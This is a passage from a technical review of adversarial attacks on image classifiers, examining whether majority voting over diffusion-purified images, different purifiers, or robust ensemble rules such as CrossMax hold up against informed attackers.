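|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30% | 8% | 0.001% |
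| 0.45 | 45% | 37% | 16% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 63% | 84% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 75% | 98% |

More draws help only when p is below one half. Above one half, they make the vote more likely to be wrong, so the attacker needs to push p past that point. Near one half, extra draws have little effect either way. At p = 0.49, for example, the defender needs about 6,800 draws to bring the vote's error down to 5%.

With more than two classes, the attacker also has to concentrate the errors enough that one wrong label becomes more likely than the correct one. If each draw has a 40% chance of getting the correct label and the other 60% is spread evenly over nine wrong labels, each wrong label gets under 7%, and a vote over many draws is almost always right.

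As N grows, the vote settles on the most likely label for that input, so voting can make a random defence resemble a deterministic one, as Wang and colleagues point out in *DiffHammer*. Voting changes the outcome only for images on which the draws disagree. After attacks of size 8/255 on three purifiers, Wang and colleagues found that some of ten draws were right and others wrong on between 33% and 46% of CIFAR-10 images. On the rest, the ten draws were all right or all wrong.

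### Do the draws share one weakness?

Whether a single perturbation can push p past one half depends on how similar the draws' weaknesses are. DiffHammer is based on the view that they are only partly similar. Once the noise values are fixed, a purification is a deterministic function, so a given perturbation either fools it or doesn't. Wang and colleagues use S₁ for the largest set of purifications that one perturbation can fool, and S₀ for the rest. Purifications in S₀ may also be vulnerable, but to different perturbations.

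By this definition, the share of purifications in S₁ is the highest p the attacker can reach. In the worst case, a two-class vote over 101 draws fails about 2% of the time if S₁ holds 40% of the purifications and about 98% of the time if it holds 60%. For a given image, the size of S₁ therefore plays the same role as the corrupted fraction in a breakdown point.

Wang and colleagues argue that standard attacks often don't find the perturbation that fools all of S₁, because EOT averages gradients over every draw, including those in S₀. They call the resulting conflict a gradient dilemma, and suggest this may arise because some classes contain several distinct types, such as breeds of dog. An attack meant to make a classifier label a cat as a dog works better if it distorts the picture towards one breed than towards all of them at once, but different purifications may pull the picture towards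 different breeds.

Their Theorem 1 gives a condition under which averaging fails. Split the purifications into groups A and B, with best perturbations r_A and r_B and losses L_A and L_B. Each loss must have a single peak with at least a certain curvature. The averaged attack then does worse than an attack on one group alone if

‖r_A − r_B‖² ≥ 8 × max{P(A) × L_A(r_A), P(B) × L_B(r_B)} / m

where P(A) and P(B) are the groups' shares and m is the smaller of their two curvatures, each weighted by its group's share. In other words, averaging fails when the two best perturbations are far apart. The theorem concerns the smooth loss that an attack climbs, which only stands in for the error rate. An attacker who could maximise p directly would never do worse than by attacking one group, since that attack is one of the options. A smooth loss can make an unsatisfying compromise between the groups look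 better than it is.

DiffHammer avoids the compromise by choosing which draws to attack. At each step, it works as follows:

1. It makes ten purifications of the current image and records the classifier's loss on each.
2. It looks for a nearby change that would fool as many of the ten as possible, and gives each purification a weight according to how likely that change is to fool it.
3. It averages the gradients using those weights and moves the image accordingly.

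To save time, it computes the full gradient through only one representative purification and uses cheap approximations for the rest.

On DiffPure, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy averaged over images and draws was 52.73% under PGD with EOT and 42.54% under DiffHammer. On the guided variant of DiffPure, it was 49.41% and 41.64%. On a third purifier, which repeatedly adjusts the image to make it more probable under a diffusion model, it was 17.99% and 16.15%, so PGD with EOT had already found most of the weaknesses the draws shared. The conflict between gradients also largely disappeared when Wang and colleagues put DiffPure in front of a classifier trained on adversarial examples. Four attacks then gave average accuracies between 51.75% and 53.65%. The added randomness made that classifier less robust, since its robust accuracy without purification was 60.0%.

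Kassis and colleagues reject the division into vulnerable and resistant purifications. The usual case for purification is that its outputs always look like natural images. For an ideal purifier, they cite a formula in which the chance of turning input x into image u is proportional to

p(u) × exp(−α‖u − x‖² / (2(1 − α)))

where p(u) is the density of natural images at u and α is the share of the signal's power left after noising. The first factor makes unnatural outputs very unlikely. The second depends on x, so by moving x the attacker changes the odds of every possible output, on every draw. A real purifier also has only a learned approximation of p(u), with errors that an attacker can exploit.

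Their Theorem 3.1 is meant to show that an ordinary attack with accurate gradients does exactly this. Let Q(x′) be the probability that the classifier gives to wrong labels, averaged over all the noise the purifier might use. The noise doesn't depend on the image, so if everything is smooth, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

∇Q(x′) = E[∇(1 − M(purified x′))]

where M is the classifier's probability for the correct label. EOT with K runs therefore gives an unbiased estimate of ∇Q, with a variance that shrinks in proportion to 1/K. Kassis and colleagues conclude that the attack reshapes the whole distribution of purified images and steers the purifier into producing images that the classifier gets wrong.

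The theorem shows that averaged gradients point towards a higher expected error despite the randomness, and that error is close to the p in the vote arithmetic. With enough runs, the gradients become as accurate as the attacker likes. But the proof puts no lower bound on the error that the attacker reaches. For some images Q may never rise above 0.2 within the budget, and for others the attack may get stuck at a local maximum. The paper describes the attacker as optimising the purifier's weights, but the attack changes only the input. The proof would also hold for any smooth random transformation, because it doesn't use any special feature of diffusion.

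The theorem does not refute DiffHammer either. Every random defence has a set S₁, and its size is the open question. An averaged gradient can also be exact but useless. If half the draws have one gradient and half have its opposite, the average is zero, even though moving in either direction would fool more of one group. Kassis and colleagues have a stronger objection to the idea that a draw stays resistant, since its output depends on the input and may change as the attack proceeds. DiffHammer partly accounts for this by recalculating its weights at every step.

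The disagreement is partly about code, because Kassis and colleagues attribute DiffHammer's advantage to faulty gradients in its implementation. When they used their own gradients and measured majority-vote accuracy, plain averaging did about as well as DiffHammer on one purifier and better on another. Both groups agree that a single perturbation can make a large share of draws fail.

### Does randomness itself protect?

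If draws share most of their weaknesses, it is unclear what the randomness contributes. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that many random defences had too little randomness to stop even attacks that ignored it. They attacked five published defences that others had already broken using EOT, but computed only one random run per step. With more steps or smaller ones, the attacks still succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. Against one defence that randomly resizes images, their attack needed 200 gradient computations, whereas the original attack had used 30,000. An attack with many small steps averages over the noise anyway, because each step uses a new random draw.

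EOT began to help the attack when the noise was stronger. Against Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), an attack aiming for a chosen wrong label succeeded 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one draw each and 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten draws each. Both take the same number of gradient computations.

Gao and colleagues then ask what happens once a defender repairs the damage that strong noise does to ordinary accuracy. They use a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a single number, from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The undefended classifier goes by the sign of the number, and the attacker can shift the number by ε. The defence adds random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Retraining teaches the classifier to subtract the mean, and a vote over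 n draws then gives

sign of (1/n) Σᵢ sgn(x + θᵢ − 1)

where θᵢ is the noise in draw i and sgn is +1 or −1. As n grows, this becomes the sign of x, which is the undefended classifier. For ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give the following percentages.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
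| Noise, no retraining | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
| Noise and retraining | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| Noise, retraining and a large vote | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, where the noisy classifier looks best and each repair reduces its advantage. They prove that in this setting robustness always falls as the classifier becomes less sensitive to the defence's noise. In the last column, which counts all inputs, voting raises accuracy under attack from 63.8% to 69.1%. The noisy classifier seemed more robust only because the noise had already made it misclassify many of the inputs that an attack would have overturned. Voting does no harm here, but it only restores exactly the performance the defender had before adding the noise.

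The model has no repair step, so it can't be used to determine what happens with purification. A large vote over purified images approaches the most likely label after purification. That label may be better than the undefended classifier's if the purifier removes part of the attack. Gao and colleagues saw the predicted effect in image defences that don't use a generative model. They applied up to six random transformations to photographs and took a vote over 500 predictions. Training the network on transformed images restored its accuracy on unattacked images to above 90%, but the attack's success rate then rose to nearly 100%.

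Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, tested this on diffusion purifiers by giving the attacker the random values that the defence would use. They compared two versions of DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The first uses fresh randomness when adding and removing noise, and the second only when adding it. Against an attacker who didn't know the noise and averaged ten runs per step, the first version's accuracy was 47.27% and the second's was 42.19%. When the attacker learned only the noise added at the start, the second version lost almost all its robustness, but the first kept a significant part. The first version lost most of the rest once the attacker also knew the noise used in denoising. *PurSAMERE* reports accuracies of 16.8% for the first version and 4.98% for the second when the attacker knows all the noise.

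Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers are robust mainly because randomness keeps the attacker from finding the best direction, and that they may be poor at removing perturbations. For voting, their results suggest that some weaknesses are specific to one draw and others are shared by many. An attacker who knows the noise has to fool only one draw and succeeds on most images, so nearly every draw has some weakness. An attacker who doesn't know the noise must find a weakness that many draws share, and still succeeds on more than half the images. When the attacker averaged ten runs per step instead of using one, accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points on all four purifiers they tested, which would not happen if the draws had nothing in common.

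Keeping the noise secret matters a great deal with a single draw, but it should matter much less with a vote over 101 draws, because the attacker's own 101 draws give nearly the same picture as the defender's. The variety of the draws still matters in a large vote, since one perturbation has to fool most of them at once, even if the defender publishes every noise pattern in advance. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a random defence also test it without randomness. For a vote, the natural test is to use a fixed, published list of noise patterns. If accuracy holds up, the protection comes from variety, and the defender has no reason to draw new noise each time and accept the risk that repeated submissions bring.

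Liu and colleagues' own remedy is to train the purifier's diffusion model on images with adversarial perturbations. *PurSAMERE* reports that this raised accuracy against an attacker who knows the noise from 4.98% to 39.16% for the version with deterministic denoising. The fully random version barely changed, from 16.8% to 17.09%.

*PurSAMERE* removes the randomness entirely. It searches near the input for a point that a diffusion-type model can reconstruct well after noise is added, and it favours points where small changes have little effect on how well the model does this. The search always uses the same noise samples, so each input has exactly one reconstruction, p is either 0 or 1, and voting would add nothing. With the widest search, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.68% on clean images and 69.08% under an attack of size 8/255 by an attacker who knew the noise samples. A narrower search raised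 clean accuracy to 91.18% but lowered accuracy under attack to 48.17%.

The 69.08%, though much higher than Liu and colleagues' figures, is probably too high because the attack relied on BPDA, a crude gradient approximation. In tests by Du, Hill and Cai, BPDA made diffusion purification look far stronger than it was. *PurSAMERE* shows that a purifier without randomness is practical, but whether it is more robust will remain unknown until someone attacks it with accurate gradients.

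### Do different purifiers fail together?

A defender might seek more variety by using different purifiers as members instead of repeated draws from one. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well an attack on one purifier transfers to others. They built perturbations of size 4/255 against a fast diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, averaging five random runs per step. They then ran the same altered images through eight other purifiers: two blurring filters, JPEG compression and five diffusion methods. The attacker had no access to these targets. The same classifier followed every purifier.

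The attack fooled the classifier on 58.0% to 96.2% of images, depending on the purifier. With DiffPure, it succeeded on 63.6% of images, compared with 6.0% for an ordinary PGD attack on the classifier alone. Even without an attack, the classifier misclassified 2% to 13% of purified images, so a small part of the attack's success isn't due to the perturbation.

Given these numbers, a vote among different purifiers looks unpromising. The average attack success rate over the eight purifiers is 79.5%, so five or more of them must have failed together on at least 59% of the images. The correct label could still win some of those votes if the wrong labels disagreed, but those images would violate the assumption of any rule designed for a corrupted minority. Picking one of the eight purifiers at random for each request would fail 79.5% of the time on average.

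Attacks do not transfer equally between defenses, however. Perturbations built against a blurring filter worked almost every time on both filters but succeeded on less than 8% of images with DiffPure. Stronger purifiers seem to remove the patterns that get past weaker ones, while a pattern that survives a diffusion purifier usually survives a blur too. Attacks transferred much less often in absolute terms between classifiers trained on adversarial examples. Among four such classifiers of different designs, an attack built on one succeeded on another only 5.8% of the time on average, compared with 14% to 42% on the classifier it was built on.

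To look for a cause, Wang, Zheng and colleagues mapped where each purifier's output still responded to small random changes in the input. The maps of every pair of purifiers had a positive similarity score. These scores are weaker evidence than the attacks, because two maps that both mark most of the image as sensitive will score as similar even if they have no finer detail in common.

A more serious objection is that all the purifiers shared one classifier, so the common weakness might lie in the classifier. The paper replies that, if so, attacks built against the blurring filters would also have worked on DiffPure, and they didn't. This shows that the purifier matters, but it doesn't show that the same images would fool a different classifier. A vote that varied both the purifier and the classifier might do better than these results suggest, though every member would still receive the same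 altered image. Designs that confine an attack to a few members do so by giving each member only part of the input.

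## How well does a majority vote over purified images hold against an informed attacker?

Kassis and colleagues ran the most direct test of voting over purified images. When their attack kept to the usual pixel budget, a vote over ten purified copies of each image was correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images for DiffPure and 17% for a guided purifier. When the attack made smooth changes limited by visibility instead of a pixel budget, the vote was correct on at most 3% of images.

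### The test

GDMP, the close relative of DiffPure mentioned earlier, guides each denoising step so that the result stays near the incoming image. On CIFAR-10 it purifies every image four times, with less noise each time than DiffPure uses in its single pass. Both purifiers were paired with WideResNet-70-16, a large standard classifier, on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, Kassis and colleagues used WideResNet-50-2 and DeiT-S. They drew 256 random test images from each dataset and allowed changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

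The white-box attack uses AutoAttack with exact gradients for up to 100 steps. At each step, the attacker purifies the current image N times and checks the N labels. The attacker stops if the attack has succeeded, and otherwise averages the gradients and changes the image again. The attack succeeds if at least one label is wrong when measuring worst-of-N accuracy, or if at least six out of ten are wrong when measuring the vote.

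The table gives the results in percent, with N = 10 on CIFAR-10 and N = 8 on ImageNet.

| Images and classifier | Purifier | Clean, one draw | Attacked, worst-of-N | Clean, vote | Attacked, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure | 89.06 | 17.19 | 91.02 | 39.45 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | GDMP | 91.80 | 7.03 | 92.19 | 16.80 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | DiffPure | 74.22 | 12.11 | 77.02 | 29.69 |
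| ImageNet, DeiT-S | DiffPure | 73.63 | 21.09 | 77.34 | 32.81 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | GDMP | 69.14 | 20.70 | 75.00 | 32.83 |

Accuracy under the majority vote is 10 to 22 percentage points higher than under the worst-of-N test, and voting also raises clean accuracy slightly. But the vote is still wrong on at least 60% of attacked images in every row. GDMP does much worse than DiffPure on CIFAR-10, probably because its guidance pulls each reconstruction back towards the attacked image.

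The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3.1 points for DiffPure's 39.45% on 256 images. The 95% interval is about 33% to 45% for DiffPure and about 12% to 21% for GDMP's 16.80%. The gap between the two purifiers is real, but a gap of a few images is too small to be evidence of a difference. DiffHammer, the attack that picks out vulnerable draws, lowered DiffPure's vote accuracy to 38.28% with the same exact gradients as the plain attack, a difference of three images. It lowered GDMP's only to 25.39%, clearly a worse result for the attacker than the plain attack's.

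### What more draws add, and what they cost

Kassis and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with one draw and with 128 draws. The time covers purifying one image on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, but not running the classifier.

| Draws | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, attacked | GDMP, clean | GDMP, attacked | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.06 | 35.16 | 91.80 | 8.59 | 5.29 |
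| 10 | 91.02 | 39.45 | 92.19 | 16.80 | 6.54 |
| 128 | 92.19 | 47.72 | 92.19 | 32.81 | 26.53 |

Extra draws add little time at first because the processor handles them in parallel. Ten draws take 24% longer than one, while 128, the most that fit in the processor's 40 GB of memory, take five times as long. ImageNet pictures are larger, so eight draws take about 25 seconds, compared with 7 for one. Kassis and colleagues suggest ten draws for everyday use on small images, and 64 to 128 where security matters more than speed.

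They also report that using more than 128 draws on CIFAR-10, or more than eight on ImageNet, brought almost no further gain. A plateau is to be expected, since a large vote settles on each image's most likely label. But a plateau at eight draws is oddly early, because a vote that small is still noisy on any image where the draws split almost evenly between labels.

The rise from 39.45% to 47.72% is hard to interpret because the attack changed along with the defence. At each step, the attacker averaged as many gradients as the defence used draws, which was ten in the first case and 128 in the second. In a separate check on one image, the noise in the averaged gradient kept falling until about 64 samples. The defence with 128 draws therefore faced a stronger attack and still did better, which suggests that the extra draws help more than the table shows.

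The stopping rule, by contrast, favours the attacker. An image counts as lost as soon as one vote goes wrong at any of the 100 steps, which gives the attacker many chances at a lucky vote. Suppose an attacked image makes each draw fail 40% of the time, always towards the same label. A vote of ten then fails 17% of the time, and the chance of at least one failure over 20 such steps is 97%. With 128 draws per vote, that chance falls to about 15%. Some of the gain from 128 draws is therefore protection against lucky votes, which is useful if the attacker can submit every intermediate image to the real system but matters little if the attacker gets one attempt.

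The single-draw row calls for even more caution because the same two accuracies, 35.16% and 8.59%, appear elsewhere in the paper for the same classifier under a different test. That test runs the attack for 20 steps and counts an image as a failure if any of 20 purifications of its final version is misclassified. The two exact matches could be a coincidence, but if they are not, the single-draw baseline is wrong, so comparing ten draws with 128 is safer. In that comparison, GDMP's gain of 16 points is well beyond what chance would explain. DiffPure's gain of 8 points is about twice its standard error if the two runs are treated as independent samples, though testing both on the same images would make the comparison more precise.

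The attacker found no failure for 45 of the 256 images in 100 steps of 128 draws each, which gives DiffPure a worst-of-N accuracy of 17.58%.

### How the gradient changes the result

All of these figures depend on the attacker having correct gradients. When Kassis and colleagues attacked the vote of ten with BPDA, which treats the purifier as returning its input unchanged, DiffPure's accuracy was 72.27%, compared with 39.45% under correct gradients. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that BPDA's approximation is nearly right for blurring filters and JPEG compression, which leave most of a picture as it was, but a diffusion purifier changes even clean images a good deal.

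Attackers can avoid the large memory use of exact gradients through checkpointing. They store only the intermediate images, then work backwards, recalculating each step when they need its gradient. This roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant.

Checkpointing is easy to get wrong. According to Kassis and colleagues, several earlier implementations rounded the time of each denoising step slightly differently in the backward pass than in the forward pass. Over DiffPure's full 100 steps, the resulting error was as large as the gradient. DiffHammer had reported a worst-of-ten accuracy of 36.91% for DiffPure under a plain gradient attack. With corrected code and AutoAttack, it was 17.19%.

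Du and colleagues show most clearly how gradient accuracy and the number of draws interact. They attacked a DiffPure-type defence on CIFAR-10 in several ways, saved the final altered images, and scored them with fresh noise, using either one draw or 50. They averaged the logits from the 50 draws instead of taking a vote. The perturbation limit was 8/255. Most rows cover 510 images, but the adjoint row covers 100.

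| How the attacker computes the gradient | Accuracy, 1 draw | Accuracy, 50 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method, as in the original DiffPure tests | 88.33 | 91.67 |
| BPDA | 80.39 | 86.08 |
| DiffAttack, which adds a loss at intermediate steps | 55.49 | 61.57 |
| Shortened copy of the denoising process | 50.39 | 50.59 |
| Exact | 43.53 | 41.76 |

The first column shows how much a weak attack can overstate a purifier's robustness, and the difference between the columns shows that it also overstates the benefit of the combination rule. Combining 50 draws seems to add three to six points against the three weakest attacks, but it takes away about two against exact gradients. Averaging, like voting, corrects errors only while most draws are correct. A weak attack leaves most of them correct, so anyone who tests a combination rule with poor gradients will probably conclude that it works.

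Voting also helped when the attacker's budget was smaller. Under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 with exact gradients, 50 draws raised accuracy from 70.00% to 77.65%. When the purifier was a poor one, a diffusion model trained on pictures of food instead of on CIFAR-10, 50 draws raised clean accuracy from 71.37% to 82.75% but lowered accuracy under attack from 13.92% to 7.65%.

Du and colleagues also object to stopping an attack at its first success, as DiffBreak does, because a single lucky draw then counts as a broken image. They re-scored DiffAttack's images with fresh noise and got 55.49% accuracy with one draw, whereas the DiffAttack paper had reported 46.88%. This difference in scoring largely explains why their results seem to conflict with DiffBreak's, where more draws helped. When the final image is scored with fresh noise, one draw is about as accurate as many against a strong attack.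 One draw is far less accurate if the attacker can keep trying, so a vote over purified images mainly protects against retries.

Separate teams now roughly agree on the accuracy of a single draw. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure on 512 images with exact gradients, 20 samples per step and 200 steps, and measured 45.83% accuracy. Doubling the samples or the steps made no real difference. Du and colleagues found 43.53% and 45.69% with two versions of their attack, and Kassis and colleagues found 48.05% with only ten steps. The original DiffPure paper had reported about 71%.

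Other purifiers have lost more accuracy under attack. One uses an energy-based model, a different kind of generative model, to make 1,500 small random adjustments to each image. Its published accuracy was 54.90% when combining 150 draws. Du and colleagues retrained it with a smoother network so that exact gradients would be informative, and their attack using those gradients reduced its accuracy to 6.08% with 50 draws. BPDA left the same smoothed version at 49.80%, so the smoothing itself accounted for little of the drop.

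A vote over MimicDiffusion's outputs did worse against an informed attacker than a vote over ordinary DiffPure, although MimicDiffusion had looked stronger than any of these defenses, with published accuracy above 92% under attack. It builds its output from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as a guide, so nothing of the attacked image enters the output directly. The guidance is itself a gradient, so computing how the input affects the output requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out unless the user asks for them. Kassis and colleagues included them in an attack with a budget of 8/255 and 128 draws. On two classifiers, worst-of-N accuracy fell to 2.73% and 4.30%, and vote accuracy fell to 25.78% and 27.73%, compared with 47.72% for a vote over ordinary DiffPure with the same number of draws.

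### Why smooth changes get through

An ordinary attack shifts neighbouring pixels in unrelated directions, which produces a fine, grainy pattern. Kassis and colleagues reasoned that the vote kept some accuracy because the purifier's noise hides this pattern well. They therefore built a second attack that moves neighbouring pixels together. Its changes are low-frequency, meaning they vary slowly across the picture, and look more like slight shifts in colour or shading.

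A simplified denoiser shows why broad, smooth changes survive purification. It estimates the true value of a noisy pixel by averaging nearby pixels that are expected to be similar. Averaging over a patch of 8 by 8 pixels cuts the standard deviation of DiffPure's noise from 0.32 to 0.04. A grainy attack pattern mostly cancels in the same average because its positive and negative changes offset each other. But if the attacker has raised the whole patch by 0.063, the equivalent of 8/255, the average keeps the full shift, which is now larger than the remaining noise. The denoiser also has no basis for removing the shift, because real photographs contain patches that are slightly lighter or redder than their surroundings. Every draw retains much the same change, so clean draws don't form a majority in the vote.

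Wang, Zheng and colleagues drew response maps for several purifiers, and the maps fit this account. In most places, the purifiers smoothed a small change into a steady shift in one direction rather than reversing it.

Kassis and colleagues tested the attack on majority votes over 128 purified copies of each CIFAR-10 image and eight of each ImageNet image. Accuracy without the attack was between 72% and 93%. The table gives the vote's accuracy under attack, in percent.

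| Images and classifier | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 2.73 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 3.13 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 0.00 | 0.39 |

The highest accuracy was 3.13%, or eight images out of 256. The same classifier, purifier and number of draws had kept 47.72% accuracy under the ordinary attack. Training the classifier on adversarial examples didn't help. With DiffPure in front of such a classifier, accuracy was 0.78%.

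The 3% under this attack is not directly comparable with the 48% under the 8/255 limit, because the two attacks limit changes differently. This one requires a score of at most 0.05 on LPIPS, which measures visible difference by comparing how a trained neural network responds to the two images. It sets no limit on how far a single pixel may move, so smooth changes can exceed 8/255 in places. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of smoothness from that of size. Testing smooth changes limited to 8/255 would do so.

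Another problem with LPIPS is that it is itself a neural network, so an attacker who optimises against it may find changes that people notice but that it scores as small. The threshold of 0.05 comes from earlier work on removing watermarks and fooling image-matching systems. It kept changes hard to see there, but may not do so for every other kind of change.

Still, the pixel budget was a stand-in for "a person would not notice", and someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter has no reason to respect it. The DiffPure paper had tested its defence against an attack that bends the image slightly and also has no pixel budget. Kassis and colleagues tried that attack on the vote as well. It succeeded everywhere, but they rejected it because it visibly damaged ImageNet pictures. The low-frequency result is good evidence that voting over diffusion purifications does not protect against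 an attacker who is free to choose the form of the change. It remains unclear how well the vote would hold against smooth changes within the usual budget. Lin and colleagues have since included a low-frequency change in their adaptive tests.

### Do stronger purifiers help?

A better purifier might make the vote more robust, because the vote depends on the accuracy of its individual draws. Li and colleagues retrained a diffusion model, ADBM, for purification. An ordinary diffusion model learns to recover clean images from noisy versions of them. ADBM learns to recover them from noisy attacked images, which should teach it to remove the attack along with the noise. Under exact-gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, it was 4.4 points more robust than DiffPure on average. This gain is useful but leaves single-draw accuracy near one half, where a vote adds little.

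In the same paper, Li and colleagues replaced DiffPure's random denoising with a deterministic version and then reduced the number of denoising steps from 100 to one. Clean accuracy fell from 93.50% to 91.80%, and accuracy under attack stayed at about 41%, compared with 45.83% for the full random process. The draws still differ because the noise added at the start is random, so a defender could vote over 100 one-step draws with roughly the compute of one 100-step draw. This probably wouldn't stop low-frequency attacks, however, because a one-step denoiser scored 0% in the only later test that included one.

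In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to compress and decompress each image before classification, without adding noise. The method is deterministic, so voting over repeated runs would add nothing. Some of the networks they tested are trained only to stay close to the original pixels, while others also learn to fill in realistic detail, such as leaf texture that compression has removed. The realistic ones were much harder to attack. On ImageNet at 8/255, one network kept 21.18% accuracy in its realistic mode and 8.60% in its plain mode. At 4/255, the best realistic network kept 39.00%, more than DiffPure kept with a vote of eight draws in any of the ImageNet tests above. This comparison favors compression, though, because Räber and colleagues generally ran their attacks for ten steps and DiffBreak ran for 100.

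The only direct reply to the low-frequency attack comes from Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*. Their purifier doesn't add noise and remove it in a single pass. It adjusts the incoming image many times, and at each adjustment it makes reconstructions at two or three noise levels and combines them into a target. With two levels, the target is

target = coarse + γ × (fine − coarse)

where "coarse" is the reconstruction from heavy noise, which has lost more of the attack but also more detail, and "fine" is the one from light noise. This is also a rule for combining reconstructions, but it combines pictures before classification instead of predictions after it. The best setting against ℓ∞ attacks was γ = 1.5, which gives the coarse picture a weight of −0.5. At γ = 3, accuracy under attack dropped from 87% to 56%, because the formula then magnifies any disagreement between the two.

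The strongest version adds a second network that has learned from adversarial examples what an attacker's changes tend to look like. Under the low-frequency attack, it had 90.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while DiffPure with a newer diffusion model had 0%. AAOpt, an earlier purifier by the same two researchers, had 85.41%. It also has such a second network but works at one noise level at a time. The test used 64 images and three trials.

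Both purifiers did far better than a vote over ordinary diffusion purifications, but the paper's further tests are a reason not to rely on these numbers yet. The main tests used a one-step approximation of the purifier's gradient, and the version without the second network scored 88.27%. When Wesego and Rooshenas attacked through the whole sequence of adjustments, on 128 images, that version scored only 71.09%. The version with the second network scored 87.50%, close to AAOpt's 85.54%. They also re-examined CLIPure, another purifier that works by repeated adjustment. Its reported accuracy under AutoAttack was 91.1%, but that test had cut the gradient inside the adjustment loop, and accuracy was 0% when they restored it.

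## Do robust rules make ensembles harder to fool, or only harder to test?

Purified copies of one image tend to fail together because they come from one purifier and go to one classifier. Classifiers that have learned in different ways should share fewer weaknesses. If an attack fools fewer than half of them, a vote or a median can still give the right answer. Researchers have tried ordinary voting among classifiers that already resist attack, and CrossMax, a rule designed to resist attackers. Both rules are hard to attack with gradients, so a high robustness score may only be a sign of gradient masking.

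### Voting among defended models

*Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) combined three CIFAR-10 classifiers that were already fairly hard to fool. All three had learned from attacked images with correct labels, a method called adversarial training. One used the original PGD version, and the others used two later versions, TRADES and MART. Individually, they kept 46.94%, 54.08% and 54.86% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of about 8/255.

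Summing the three models' logits gave 51.9% accuracy under attack, worse than using TRADES or MART alone. On the images altered to fool the sum, TRADES was still right 65.5% of the time and MART 66.8%, but the PGD model only 48.8%. The PGD model was often so confident in its wrong answer that it outweighed the two correct models, because a single outlier can dominate a mean of logits. A majority vote among the same three models reached 57.32%.

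A vote is hard to attack because a small change to the image usually changes no member's label, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker needs a smooth stand-in to attack, in the hope that the result also fools the vote. Devvrit and colleagues tried several alternatives to the sum of the logits, the only stand-in used at the time, and the choice made a large difference.

| Attack on the three-model vote | Accuracy left (%) |
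|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the sum of the logits | 65.22 |
| Black-box search that sees only the final label | 62.57 |
| Attack on each pair of members in turn | 60.59 |
| AutoAttack on the weakest member that is still correct | 57.32 |

At each step, the last attack finds the members that still give the correct label, picks the one that assigns it the lowest probability, and changes the image slightly to fool that member alone. It repeats this until the vote is wrong. An attack on the sum can use its whole budget making one member more and more wrong, even though this no longer affects the vote once that member's label has flipped.

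Someone who used only the sum would have reported 65%. The 57.32% is also only an upper limit, since a better attack might lower it. It is 2.5 points above the best single model, but the ensemble takes three times the computation.

The gain seems to come from differences between the models. A vote among three TRADES models that differed only in their random starting points kept 54.90%, less than a point above a single TRADES model. Replacing one of the three with the weaker PGD model raised this to 56.03%. Devvrit and colleagues also compared the perturbations that fooled each model by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine averaged 0.485 between two TRADES models and 0.20 between a TRADES model and a PGD model.

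So adding a weak but different member helped when the ensemble voted, although it had hurt when the members' outputs were summed. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that ensembles of vision encoders, the networks that turn a picture into input for a language model, are no more robust than their least robust encoder. Encoders pass on features instead of voting on a label, so the others probably can't outvote a corrupted one.

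### How CrossMax works

CrossMax also aims to stop one confident member from deciding the result. It takes the members' logits z(i, k), for member i and class k, and does three things:

1. a(i, k) = z(i, k) − maxⱼ z(i, j). Each member's favourite class becomes 0 and the rest become negative.
2. b(i, k) = a(i, k) − maxₘ a(m, k). For each class, the member most favourable to it becomes 0 and the others fall below.
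3. score(k) = medianᵢ b(i, k). The class with the highest score wins.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan take the median value for each class when the ensemble's members are equally good models. When the members are layers of one network, they take the k-th highest value instead, usually the second or third, because early layers are less accurate than late ones.

The idea comes from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so an absurdly high bid does not set the price. In CrossMax, the members' scores for each class act as the bids, and the rule ignores the top score and uses a lower-ranked one. An attacker who raises the score that currently counts may push it past another member's, and then a different member's score counts. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a cat-and-mouse game that makes the attacker's job harder. The second subtraction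 is meant to stop a class from winning just because one member scores it very highly.

In this example, four members classify the input as a dog, and an attacker has made the fifth very confident that it is a car. Each cell lists the values for dog, wolf and car.

| Member | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 0 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, −1, −5 |
| 2 | 6, 3, 1 | 0, −3, −5 | 0, −2, −5 |
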